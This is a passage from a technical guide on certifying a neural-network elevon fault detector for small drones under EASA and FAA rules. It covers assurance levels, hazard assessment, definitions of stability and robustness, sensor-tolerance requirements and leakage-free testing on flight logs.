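| III | The national authority, mostly from the manufacturer's declarations | D if an error could directly cause loss of control (2023 proposal) |
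| IV | EASA, which issues a design verification report | C accepted if an error could directly cause loss of control |
| V–VI | EASA, which issues a type certificate | D, C or B, according to severity |

The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the same scale, and the system-safety requirements in its *OSO 5* also begin at SAIL III. If the operator claims high robustness for a measure such as a parachute, the designer needs an EASA design verification report even below SAIL IV.

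From SAIL III upwards, someone may examine the detector, but there is no published method for doing so. The SAIL III proposal excluded AI and stated that AI would need its own demonstration of compliance. The SAIL IV document also excludes AI, as does the SAIL V–VI version, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), which advises applicants to contact EASA early. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* (2025) reported that the last two SAIL III documents were open for comment until 12 September 2025, so an applicant should check whether the latest version of each still excludes AI.

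At SAIL III, the absence of a method is easy to overlook because a manufacturer can declare that its drone complies, and the authority may not look at the evidence until a later inspection. But a declaration that relies on a document excluding AI does not cover the network, and the manufacturer would have to explain that after an accident. Up to SAIL III, but not at SAIL IV, EASA also accepts an approach based on functional tests of the drone, which suits a neural network better than tracing code does.

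### The United States

Most small drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) that stay within the pilot's sight. The drone needs no airworthiness certificate and nobody reviews its code, but the remote pilot has to check before take-off that it is in a safe condition. To fly beyond sight under Part 107, an operator has to get a waiver by convincing the FAA that the operation is safe. If the waiver application relies on the detector to protect people, the FAA can ask how well the detector works, but Part 107 contains no software standard for judging it.

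In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets FAA-accepted industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. A reviewer would judge the detector against those standards. If none of them covered machine learning, the manufacturer would be in much the same position as a European one at SAIL III. The final rule may differ from the proposal, so a manufacturer would need to check the current text.

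Type certification is also possible. The FAA has used it for small delivery drones, based largely on flight tests showing that the complete aircraft is durable and reliable. Such tests would reveal little about the example detector unless the testers deliberately made elevons stick.

### Rules written for AI

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which EASA has to carry over into aviation. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and by 10 September EASA had not published its responses, according to Ryan.

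A second proposal would write this general framework into the rules for individual parts of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date. EASA's terms of reference list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected, so drone makers should expect the proposal to cover them. The first step may not be binding. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) reports that EASA planned to begin with soft law, such as detailed specifications.

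The first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, which could leave out the roles in which the example detector matters most. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, describes four levels of AI, 0 to 3. A detector that alerts the remote pilot would be level 1, assistance. One that switches the flight controls automatically might be level 2 if the pilot supervises it, or level 3, advanced automation, if the pilot has little or no chance to intervene. Meaningful supervision seems doubtful, because the Minnesota group's longest tolerable delay was nine seconds and the detector would use some of that. An applicant should ask EASA which level applies instead of assuming that a small network counts as assistance.

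Level 3 appears in EASA's AI concept paper. EASA published the proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance, and it is useful to an applicant mainly for anticipating the questions EASA's specialists are likely to ask.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA plans to work within existing safety requirements, proceed in small steps, use industry standards where possible, and treat models that are frozen before use separately from those that keep learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says both agencies are still developing guidance and adapting established principles to learned software. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends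 new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

European and US regulators could therefore use an industry standard, but none is ready for them to accept. EASA's rules would state what an applicant must achieve, and ED-324/ARP6983 could become an accepted way to achieve it. A team can already assess hazards and set the assurance level with methods that reviewers know, because the draft relies on existing safety processes to assess an ML constituent, according to de Cacqueray and colleagues.

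### A hazard assessment for the elevon detector

The functional hazard assessment has to cover each use of the detector's output separately. EASA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill at least one person. A hazardous failure can destroy the drone but isn't expected to kill anyone, a major one significantly reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's workload, and a minor one might mean a change of flight plan. At SAIL IV a crash is normally hazardous, because the method assumes that 99 in 100 losses of control kill nobody.

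At SAIL V and VI, EASA assigns assurance level B to catastrophic failures, C to hazardous ones and D to major ones, each one level lower than in the usual airliner scheme. A team that used the airliner scheme would assign level B to a hazardous failure and wrongly conclude that the draft standard, which goes no higher than level C, did not apply.

The illustrative assessment below assumes that the example drone relies on the detector to survive an elevon fault, except in the maintenance role, and that a crash at SAIL V or VI would probably kill someone.

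| Role | Missed detection | False alarm | Likely severity at SAIL IV | Level at SAIL IV | Level at SAIL V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance log | A worn servomotor stays in service until the next inspection | A technician inspects a healthy servomotor | Minor or none | None | None |
| Alert to the remote pilot | The pilot gets no warning and may lose the drone | The pilot ends a healthy flight early | Missed detection hazardous; false alarm minor | C, perhaps lower if the pilot has other cues | B |
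| Automatic landing | The drone flies on and may crash | The drone lands unnecessarily at a prepared site | Missed detection hazardous; false alarm minor or major | C | B |
| Automatic parachute | The drone crashes with its parachute still packed | A healthy drone comes down wherever it happens to be | Missed detection catastrophic if the approval relies on the parachute; false alarm hazardous | C | B |
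| Reconfiguration of the flight controls | The normal controller keeps using a stuck elevon and the drone may crash | The autopilot gives up a working elevon and may lose control | Both hazardous | C | B |

At SAIL IV, the level C ceiling does not rule out using the draft standard for any of these roles. At SAIL V or VI, it rules out the standard for every role except the maintenance log, unless the design lowers the required level. At SAIL III, the 2023 proposal would put the most demanding roles at level D. A network with the same 6,944 weights could therefore need level D over farmland and level B over a city.

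The maintenance role is harmless only while nobody relies on the detector. If the operator starts skipping inspections because the log shows no faults, a missed detection can leave a failing servomotor on the aircraft, so the team has to repeat the assessment.

False alarms can determine the assurance level a drone needs. At SAIL IV, EASA calls for software assurance where a development error could directly cause loss of control, meaning that nothing else has to go wrong. A false alarm that fires the parachute meets this condition because EASA counts erroneous parachute activation as loss of control, even though the parachute makes the descent less dangerous. If the network is too sensitive, a brief gyro disturbance could trigger such an alarm, so the network's stability matters even on a drone whose elevons never fail.

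A missed detection does harm only if an elevon has also failed. For a drone like the Vireo, which had three servomotor failures in 35 flights, this is a weak reason for the applicant to claim that a missed detection is not a direct cause of a crash and that the network therefore needs no software assurance. EASA calls a failure probable if it is likely to happen at least once in the life of each drone, and the SAIL III proposal treated every failure as at least that likely when the manufacturer had no service experience. If an elevon will almost certainly fail at some point, the detector is in practice the only thing preventing a crash.

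**How many faults the detector may miss.** EASA accepts a qualitative assessment at SAIL IV, but if that is inconclusive it expects the applicant to show that technical failures cause fewer than $10^{-5}$ losses of control per flight hour. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of elevon failures per hour and $m$ the share that the detector misses or reports too late. If the backup controller always works and nothing else on the drone ever fails, then

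$$\lambda\, m < 10^{-5}$$

If elevons fail once per 1,000 hours, the detector may miss at most 1 per cent of failures. The Minnesota group's theoretical estimate is $2.2 \times 10^{-2}$ failures per hour, though this covers a whole aircraft and not just its elevons. At that rate, the detector may miss only about one failure in 2,200. The Minnesota methods caught ten or eleven faults out of eleven, which is far too small a sample to support either miss rate. Fitting better servomotors may be cheaper than proving that a network is this reliable.

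Parachute deployment and reconfiguration, the two most ambitious roles, receive different kinds of credit. Firing the parachute counts as loss of control even when an elevon really has failed, so it does not improve the drone's reliability figure. The parachute helps earlier in the assessment, by reducing the ground risk and possibly the SAIL. Reconfiguration can improve the reliability figure, because a drone that keeps flying under control to a planned landing has not lost control. However, the detector may report the wrong elevon, an error the table omits. The backup controller would then send commands to the stuck elevon and leave the working one unused. A team should assess this error separately, since an overall detection rate can hide it.

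For catastrophic failures at SAIL V and VI, EASA allows a lower assurance level if two independent parts of the system would both have to fail. Each part can then be at level C, and the draft standard applies again. Independence is hard to achieve on a 1.5 kg aircraft. EASA lists common causes of failure for applicants to check, including shared hardware, software, power and input data. A second detector that read the same gyros would fail the input data check.

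The detector itself can also fail, and nobody would notice until an elevon failed. EASA recommends pre-flight checks or built-in tests to limit how long such a failure can stay hidden. On the example drone, the flight computer could feed the network a stored recording of a stuck elevon before each take-off and check that the alarm sounds.

### A trial at level D

The closest published attempt to apply existing certification rules to a neural network is for a different task, finding airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed a hypothetical system for this task and considered three roles for the same network. They assigned level D to reading signs aloud to the pilot, because the pilot can still see the signs. They assigned level C to braking the aircraft at a "do not enter"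 sign, because the pilot can override it, and level B or A to steering an autonomous aircraft.

The group then worked through the 11 development and verification objectives that DO-178C sets at level D. Their main step was to treat the training images, together with the written requirements, as the software's high-level requirements, so reviewers could check the images for accuracy and consistency as they would check text. The group sorted the test images into folders named after requirements, which gave simple traceability. They trained and tested the network on 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 frames from public videos. The network found more than 99 per cent of the signs, against a requirement of 95 per cent. The group concluded that a network can meet all the level D objectives.

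The approach is sensible and a small team could afford it, but it was a self-assessment with no certification authority involved. The group left out the work on the target computer, arguing that conventional methods would cover it. Several of their choices would also draw questions if the developers of the elevon detector copied them:

- They calculated "precision" as correct detections divided by the number of real signs. This measures missed signs and ignores false alarms, although some robustness tests did use images without signs.
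- In poor light, a test passed if the network either found the sign or reported nothing. By that criterion, an elevon detector that went silent in turbulence would pass.
- They divided the simulator images at random. The simulator photographed each sign from many positions, so near-copies could have ended up in both the training and test sets.
- They used the real images for testing and afterwards for further training, so those images can no longer serve as an independent test.

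These points show that a team can satisfy the wording of the objectives with fairly thin evidence, but they don't undermine the argument that level D is achievable. Dmitriev and colleagues found that structural coverage and low-level requirements were still a problem from level C upwards. Their suggested remedies included using dissimilar redundant networks to reduce the level from C to D, and monitoring the network's internal values in flight for signs of unfamiliar input. They were still evaluating these ideas.

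An example in the Airbus paper by de Cacqueray and colleagues is also assigned level D. Its network locates a receiver aircraft during aerial refuelling, and one system requirement is that the network's effect on safety be no worse than minor. The designers must meet this requirement by ensuring that a wrong output cannot do much damage. For a small company, limiting the network's authority in this way is likely to cost less than proving the network at a higher level.

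### Airliner evidence on a small budget

Baskaya and colleagues noted that budgets may rule out duplicate hardware in the open category and in parts of the specific category. The manufacturers with the most reason to use a software detector are therefore often the least able to pay for airliner-style plans, reviews, traceability records and independent checks.

Regulators reply that the required rigour scales with risk. EASA wrote in 2026 that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. In practice, rigour largely does scale with risk for conventional drone systems. At SAIL III and IV, applicants can follow a simplified safety analysis, EUROCAE's *Guidelines for UAS safety analysis for the Specific category* (2020), which costs non-members 190 euros. EASA requires no assurance work on software if another part of the system can prevent loss of control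 after an error in it. According to the SAIL IV document, assurance below level C may be enough in some cases, and standards bodies are developing more proportionate methods.

The requirements no longer scale with risk when the detector is a neural network. A manufacturer at SAIL III that used the Minnesota residual could follow the simplified analysis and a level D software process. If it replaced those few lines of code with the example network, it could no longer use the published method and would have to negotiate its own, although the risk to people on the ground might be no greater. A simplified method for small frozen networks at level D would help more drone makers than any extension of the draft standard to level B.

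Small companies have no good claim to a weaker safety target, because a person under the flight path faces the same danger whoever built the drone. They can reduce the burden by choosing where to fly and what the network may do. The example drone could start in the open category or at a low SAIL, with the detector only writing to the maintenance log. Those flights would also begin a service record. EASA accepts service history only if the applicant owns the fleet's data or has permission to use it, and the design and operating conditions are closely similar to those in the application. The company should therefore record flights in the conditions where it later wants the detector to act.

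## Defining stability and robustness and writing them as requirements

Engineers on a drone project use "stability" for at least four properties, each of which needs its own evidence. Flight-control engineers use it to describe the aircraft's motion, such as whether the drone returns to steady flight after a gust.

If a learning algorithm is stable, retraining with one flight left out or a few mislabelled should produce a network that gives much the same verdicts. EASA's concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) asks for an analysis of this stability under objective LM-11. It lists replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random starting weights and the tuning of training settings as possible causes of instability. The example team could train twenty networks, each with different starting weights and one flight left out, and count the test inputs on which they disagree. Wide disagreement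 would suggest that some of the chosen network's verdicts depend on chance. Agreement would be little evidence that the networks tolerate gyro noise, because all twenty could be equally sensitive to it.

Model stability describes how the verdict of a single network with frozen weights responds to slight shifts in its inputs. Under EASA's objective LM-12, the applicant should verify this for the trained model throughout its operational design domain, and IMP-09 covers the same check on the flight version.

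People also call a detector stable if it performs as well in its third year of service as in its first. Its weights don't change in that time, but servomotors wear and operators fit new cameras. The draft standard on testing neural networks with statistical methods, DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), would require its users to regularly collect data from service and test the network on it against the original thresholds. A detector can fail this test even if it passed every model-stability test before delivery.

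### How the published definitions differ

SAE International and EUROCAE gave no definition in their presentation of Draft 7 of the aviation standard. They described a performance-based approach, in which safety means meeting performance thresholds and keeping errors acceptable. SAE International's taxonomy sets no objectives. For now, an applicant has to use a definition from another source and state that source and its date.

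Several definitions of stability and robustness are available. *Safe Design of Stable Neural Networks for Fault Detection in Small UAVs* (Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues, 2022) defines stability for networks that detect elevon faults, so its definition is the closest match to the example. Kaakai and Pesquet-Popescu co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 account of WG-114's work. *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine* (Shi-Garrier, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the French civil aviation university, starts from EASA's 2021 definition of robustness and divides it into parts. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, uses a single term for all of these properties.

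| Source | Stability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Behaviour under expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the domain | Behaviour in adverse conditions: rare cases inside the domain, inputs from outside it, and inputs chosen to cause errors |
| ISO/IEC, draft (December 2025) | "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input" | Keeping the level of performance under any circumstances, inside or outside the domain |
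| Gupta and colleagues (2022) | The extent to which a model continues "to operate correctly despite small perturbations in its inputs" | A synonym for stability in this line of research |
| Shi-Garrier (October 2024) | Behaviour under small perturbations inside the domain; separately, behaviour when the model's own parameters change slightly | Keeping performance under all foreseeable conditions, which includes stability |
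| Dalla Corte (March 2026) | No separate term | Intended behaviour with abnormal or unknown inputs, and an equivalent response close to any input |

The difference between "invariant" and "correctly" matters most in practice. A detector that always reports "healthy" is perfectly stable under the ISO/IEC wording, but under the wording of Gupta and colleagues it is stable only while the elevons work. A team that quotes the ISO/IEC definition therefore needs a second requirement for correctness.

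The sources also disagree about where stability ends and robustness begins. Shi-Garrier draws the line at the edge of the domain, so a chipped propeller that doubles the vibration reaching the gyros is a stability case if the team included chipped propellers in the domain and a robustness case if it didn't. EASA's two objectives overlap, because both call for tests of edge cases, where one operating parameter is unusual, and corner cases, where at least two are. The team can run each test once and cite the result under both objectives.

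Researchers call an input adversarial if someone has searched for a small change that makes the network fail. EASA lists adversarial tests under robustness, and ISO/IEC treats them as part of robustness inside the domain, while researchers often treat them as the main test of stability. Shi-Garrier argues that treating model stability as a security problem is misleading, because real attackers seldom know a model's details or have direct access to it, and noise, sensor faults and human error also cause small perturbations. A worst-case search limited to realistic sensor errors is useful evidence about how noise affects the elevon detector, even if nobody attacks the drone.

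Dalla Corte's single definition is convenient, but a team could meet only half of it and still report that its detector is robust. For example, the team could show that the detector copes with a dead gyro but never check what happens when a healthy gyro reads half a degree per second high. Readers of research papers can make the reverse mistake, because a "robust" network may have been tested only against small changes. The word "certified" also needs care, because in research "certified robustness" means a mathematical guarantee against particular perturbations. Shi-Garrier calls such proofs "verification" and keeps "certification" for the process of convincing an authority.

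His separate category for changes in parameters applies when the weights are transferred to a flight computer that stores them with fewer digits. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat preserving performance guarantees during this transfer as a fundamental requirement in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. The transfer is also why EASA asks for the stability check twice.

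For a European application, the sensible default is to define stability and robustness separately, as EASA does, and to insist on correct operation, as Gupta and colleagues do. Objective numbers may change in the third issue of EASA's concept paper, so the applicant should check the final text before copying them into a plan.

### The property in symbols

Let $x$ be one input to the example network, a list of 200 numbers, and let $v(x)$ be the verdict. A disturbance $\delta$ is a list of 200 changes, one for each number, and $\|\delta\|$ is its size. The detector is stable on a set of inputs $S$, for disturbances up to size $\varepsilon$, if

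$$v(x+\delta)=v(x)\quad\text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

This form suits a classifier, which chooses between categories. A network that estimates how much effectiveness an elevon has left, say 0.7, is doing regression and has no verdict to hold fixed. Its output $f(x)$ will always move a little, so the requirement limits the movement to an amount $\kappa$:

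$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le\kappa$$

ISO/IEC calls this second property sensitivity. The two properties are connected because the example network derives its verdict from scores. If the score for the left elevon is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the elevon stays flagged as long as no allowed disturbance can lower the score by 0.3 or more.

The property is local if $S$ contains one input, such as a particular half second of a recorded turn, and global if $S$ contains every input in the domain. A local result covers only that one input, so it may not hold for the next half second.

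No useful classifier of this kind can be globally stable. If the 200 numbers change gradually from a healthy input to one with a stuck elevon, the network's score changes smoothly and crosses the threshold somewhere on the way. Just before that crossing, a tiny disturbance is enough to change the verdict. Requiring that such disturbances never change the verdict anywhere in the domain would therefore rule out every detector except one that always gives the same answer. Regression can meet a global requirement because one limit on how far the output moves can hold everywhere, and a Lipschitz constant provides such a limit.

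A classifier requirement must specify what share of inputs must pass and how the test treats inputs near the decision boundary. If the team excludes every input scored between 0.4 and 0.6, the network's own scores determine which inputs are tested, and a network that scores half the faults in that range will have half the faults removed from the test. The team should instead define the exclusions by what is happening to the aircraft.

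### A stable verdict can be wrong

A basic stability test compares the network's decisions before and after a disturbance. ISO/IEC notes that such tests need no labelled data. The team can therefore use any flight recording, including hours of service data that nobody has examined, without the cost of labelling it. Because the test does not check the decisions against labels, it can also pass when both decisions are wrong.

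Suppose the team has 1,000 inputs with a faulty elevon. The network flags 900 of them correctly, and 850 of those verdicts stay the same under every allowed disturbance. It misses the other 100, and 80 of those verdicts also stay the same. The network is therefore stable on 930 inputs (93 per cent) but correct under every allowed disturbance on only 850 (85 per cent). The safety engineers need the second figure, which is the kind Shi-Garrier describes as worst-case accuracy.

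The 80 stable misses are the most dangerous inputs in the set. An unstable miss may correct itself when the next reading arrives with different noise, whereas a stable miss is likely to last as long as the flight conditions do. Retraining a network to be less sensitive can turn unstable misses into stable ones, so that the 93 per cent figure improves while the detector gets worse. To avoid this, the requirement should compare the disturbed verdict with the true state $y(x)$ of the elevons:

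$$v(x+\delta)=y(x)$$

### Choosing the norm

The size $\|\delta\|$ depends on a rule called a norm, which turns a list of changes into one number. The two most common choices here are the maximum norm, which takes the largest change, and the Euclidean norm, which is ordinary distance extended to 200 dimensions:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

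The same limit allows larger errors under the maximum norm than under the Euclidean norm. With a limit of 0.03, the maximum norm allows all 200 numbers to change by 0.03 at once. The Euclidean norm allows one number to change by 0.03 if the others stay fixed, or all 200 to change by about 0.002 each. A supplier who claims stability "up to 0.03" in the Euclidean norm is therefore claiming protection against errors about one-fourteenth as large when they affect every reading equally.

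The maximum norm suits sensor errors because engineers state tolerances for individual readings, but it also allows combinations of errors that real sensors never produce. For example, a gyro bias shifts all 25 readings of one gyro by the same amount, while the maximum norm also covers a disturbance that pushes the readings alternately up and down by the full tolerance. A detector that passes is also safe against the real errors, but a failure may come from an impossible input, so engineers should examine the failing disturbance before they retrain the detector.

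Neither norm is a natural measure of timing errors. Shi-Garrier describes "semantic" perturbations of images, such as rotations, which change many pixels at once but not what the picture shows. Similarly, a late reading changes many of the 200 numbers together, although the aircraft has made the same movement. If all eight signals are late by the same amount, the network receives a slightly older stretch of flight. A delay between the commands and the gyros is the harmful case, because a drone that seems to respond late resembles one with a weak elevon.

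### From sensor errors to network inputs

EASA asks that the perturbation size represent the operational design domain, so a real team should take its figures from sensor data sheets, bench measurements and flight recordings. The figures below are invented for the example drone.

| Source of error | Gyro (degrees/s) | Accelerometer (m/s²) | Elevon command (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, four standard deviations | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
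| Bias left after calibration | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Quantisation, half a step | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Delay of 5 milliseconds | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Total tolerance | 2.75 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Scaling: the network divides by | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Tolerance in network units | 0.0275 | 0.0355 | 0.0220 |

Noise is random, so the team has to decide how much of it to cover. Three standard deviations is a common choice, and normally distributed noise exceeds it in only about one reading in 370. But each input contains 150 sensor readings, so about a third of inputs would include at least one outside the allowance. Four standard deviations reduces that to about one input in a hundred. Motor vibration may produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the team should check this on recordings.

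Quantisation rounds a measurement to the nearest step the sensor can report, so the rounding error is at most half a step. The autopilot's commands are exact numbers with no noise or bias, but the software that passes them to the network may still round or delay them.

To convert a delay into an error, the team multiplies it by the fastest rate of change expected in the domain. If the roll rate can change by 200 degrees per second every second, a reading that is 5 milliseconds late can be wrong by 1 degree per second. A missed reading would be 20 milliseconds late and wrong by 4 degrees per second, which exceeds the gyro's whole tolerance, so missed readings belong with the robustness tests, along with frozen sensors and loose connectors.

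The last row uses the network's own units, and its three tolerances differ. Applying the smallest one, 0.022, to every signal would leave gyro and accelerometer errors partly uncovered. Applying the largest would require stability against command errors of 0.89 degrees, when the real limit is 0.55. It is better to divide each change by the tolerance $\tau_i$ of its own signal and then limit the result:

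$$\max_i\frac{|\delta_i|}{\tau_i}\le 1$$

Many proof methods work in the Euclidean norm, so the team also needs to express the tolerances in that norm. If all 200 numbers move by their full tolerances, the disturbance has a Euclidean length of about 0.42 in network units. Random noise typically has a length of about 0.05. The worst allowed disturbance is about eight times longer than ordinary noise and points in the direction that harms the verdict most, so a detector can pass thousands of random-noise tests and still fail a worst-case search.

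Before training a detector, the team should check that the requirement can be met. If a healthy input and a faulty one differ by less than twice the tolerance in every value, the input halfway between them is within tolerance of both, so the detector would have to call it both healthy and faulty. For the gyros, twice the tolerance is 5.5 degrees per second. An elevon at half effectiveness reduces the drone's roll authority by about a quarter, which changes the roll rate by 5 degrees per second in a gentle roll of 20 degrees per second. If the other signals barely change, no detector can meet the requirement for that fault in that manoeuvre. The overlapping accelerometer readings that Baskaya and colleagues recorded with one surface at half effectiveness suggest that this could happen in practice.

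### Repairing a requirement

Here is a requirement that looks respectable:

> Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the network's inputs shall reduce its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

This requirement is numerical and testable, but the 0.01 doesn't correspond to anything on the aircraft. That value is more than three times the example gyro's real noise and twice the accelerometer's, and it equals a quarter of a degree on commands that have no noise. The requirement also omits bias and delay.

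Accuracy is also a poor measure of how many verdicts change. Suppose the network is right on 950 of 1,000 inputs, and noise turns 30 right verdicts wrong and 30 wrong ones right. Accuracy is still 95 per cent, although 60 verdicts have changed. ISO/IEC describes two approaches, measuring the drop in overall performance and counting the individual cases that fail, and recommends the second particularly for stability inside the domain. The requirement also leaves out the operating conditions.

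A repaired version, again with illustrative figures, might read:

> The starting inputs shall come from noise-free simulated flights in every pair of operating bands, with one input per fault, taken three seconds after the fault begins. In each pair of bands, the detector shall give the correct verdict on at least 99.99 per cent of healthy inputs and 99.5 per cent of faulty inputs, and shall keep that verdict when each of the 200 numbers changes by any amount up to its tolerance. Faulty inputs within two tolerances of a healthy input do not count towards these percentages, and the team shall report their number to the safety engineers. The version on the flight computer shall meet the same limits.

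A recording already contains one set of sensor errors, so two drones making the same movement can record values up to two tolerances apart. Taking the starting inputs from noise-free simulation avoids counting the error twice. However, the evidence is then only as good as the simulator, and the team still has to test the detector on real flights.

**Operating bands.** EASA expects stability evidence to cover the whole domain and performance evidence to cover every pair of operating parameters. The example detector's seven parameters form 21 pairs. If the team divides each parameter into low, middle and high bands, each pair has nine combinations, which makes 189 groups of faulty inputs in total. ISO/IEC would have the team assess each part of the domain against its own threshold, so that good results in calm air don't hide poor ones in gusts.

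The required shares have to come from the hazard assessment. The 99.5 per cent figure uses half of the 1 per cent miss allowance at SAIL IV for elevons that fail once per 1,000 hours, and leaves the other half for faults too faint to count. Taking one input per fault prevents a single easy fault lasting a minute from contributing 3,000 passes. In fault-free flight, the detector gives 180,000 verdicts an hour, so even a required share of 99.99 per cent leaves about 18 an hour that a disturbance could turn into false alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out most noise, but it wouldn't help against a gyro bias that lasts the whole flight.

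**Inputs near the boundary.** Whether a faulty input is excluded from the set depends on how much the fault changes the flight, not on the network's score. Healthy inputs always stay in the set, because the team has chosen to treat ambiguous cases as healthy. In operation, the excluded faults are still missed detections. The clearest example is an elevon stuck at trim in level flight. If there are too many such faults, the designers need better sensors or an autopilot that makes occasional small roll commands to expose a stuck surface.

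The words "any amount" in the requirement commit the team to a proof. Tests can find a disturbance that breaks the requirement but can't show that none exists, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that its statistical methods do not provide guarantees. A team that intends only to test should write down how many disturbances it will try for each input and how it will choose them. It should also test noise, bias and delay separately before combining them. If delay alone causes the failures, fixing the timing of the signals may be easier than retraining the network.

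EASA and ISO/IEC expect the applicant to set the acceptable levels before assessing the network. Otherwise, a team that already knows its detector passes 98.7 per cent of faulty inputs can easily argue that 98.5 per cent is enough.

The tolerances also tie the requirement to particular components. If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper gyro with twice the noise, the gyro tolerance rises from 2.75 to 3.95 degrees per second, and the old stability evidence no longer covers the drone, even though the network is unchanged. The parts list should link each sensor to this requirement so that whoever approves a replacement knows to reopen the analysis.

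## Collecting flight data and testing detection performance

Simulated flights can supply the noise-free inputs for a stability requirement, but only recordings of real flights can show how often the detector misses a fault or raises a false alarm in service. A reviewer will want to know whether the recordings cover the operational design domain and are correctly labeled, and whether the team tested the detector on flights not used to build it.

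The team should log all seven operating parameters on every flight, then count the healthy minutes and the separate faults in each combination of parameter bands. If a combination is empty, they can fly again or narrow the domain. These counts measure coverage better than the number of flights does. If the example drone makes 30 flights in winds below 4 metres per second, the recordings contain no evidence about its behaviour at 10 metres per second. A long flight may also add little, since an hour of circling at one airspeed and bank angle fills only a few combinations.

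Labels are most reliable when the team causes the faults itself. For *ALFA*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) disabled a drone's engine and control surfaces from the ground and published the recordings, so they knew what had failed and when. The message that marks a fault can still appear up to 0.2 seconds late, which is ten readings for the example detector. Someone has to judge natural faults afterwards. For *UAV-SEAD*, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) had experts mark anomalies in 1,396 flight logs, and 141 logs looked abnormal but fitted no category.

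Labelling rules can also change the score of an unchanged detector. For half a second after an elevon sticks, the example network's input mixes healthy and faulty readings, and the team has to decide which label applies. An elevon stuck at trim in level flight is faulty, although the signals look healthy. Relabelling such stretches as healthy would raise the detection rate by hiding missed detections. The team should set its rules before testing and base each label on the state of the elevon, regardless of how the signals look.

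### How overlapping windows inflate accuracy

Each half-second input window to the example network overlaps almost completely with the next. If a developer randomly assigns 70 per cent of these windows to training and 30 per cent to testing, both immediate neighbours of a test window will also be in the test set about 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The other 91 per cent of test windows have a near-copy in the training set, almost always with the same label. A program that copied the label of the most similar training window would probably score close to 100 per cent without learning anything about elevons that applies to the next flight.

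*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) measured this effect, known as data leakage, on a different task, identifying which of two drone models had sent a radio signal. When segments were randomly divided between training and testing, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.742. This score combines missed and wrong identifications into one number between 0 and 1. When the test recordings were absent from training, the score fell to 0.455, no better than guessing, because the classifier had learned to recognise recordings instead of drones.

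Some published methods solve part of the problem. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of machines run to failure, cuts each recording into separate chunks before forming windows, so that test windows cannot overlap training windows. *AeroTSBoost* (2026) trains on the earlier part of each drone log and tests on the later part, which the paper describes as reducing leakage without eliminating it. But training and test data from the same flight share the same wind, trim and gyro bias, whereas every flight in service is new to the detector.

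Test data can influence a model in less obvious ways. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a paper on bearing faults, warns against selecting features or adding altered copies of the data before splitting it, and against comparing many models on one test set. The example team should therefore assign each flight to a set before calculating scaling constants or adding simulated noise.

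Splitting the data by file may not keep the training and test sets independent. ALFA's 47 sequences are extracts from longer recordings, some of which contain several fault tests. Two sequences from the same flight could end up in different sets, so the team has to trace each file back to its flight.

### The ENAC flight logs

The public recordings closest to the example come from ENAC, the French civil aviation university. In *Real-time Fault Detection on Small Fixed-Wing UAVs using Machine Learning*, Bronz, Baskaya and colleagues (2020) recorded eleven flight logs and used them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates healthy from faulty points by the boundary with the widest possible gap on either side. The classifier detected losses of control effectiveness with up to 95 per cent accuracy in real flights, despite noisy measurements, a limited radio link and a warped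 wing.

Kumar, Wang and colleagues, in *Building on Prior Lightweight CNN Model Combined with LSTM-AM Framework*, later trained a neural network on logs from four days in July 2020 and described the aircraft, which weighs 0.75 kg, has a wingspan of 1.2 m and flies at 12 m/s. The network's inputs are three accelerations, three rotation rates and two surface commands, the same eight signals that the example detector uses. The ENAC researchers injected the faults in software. In the faulty stretches on 12 and 13 July, the right control surface had 30 per cent of its normal effectiveness. The logs of 21 and 23 July add seven levels of lost effectiveness on the left surface.

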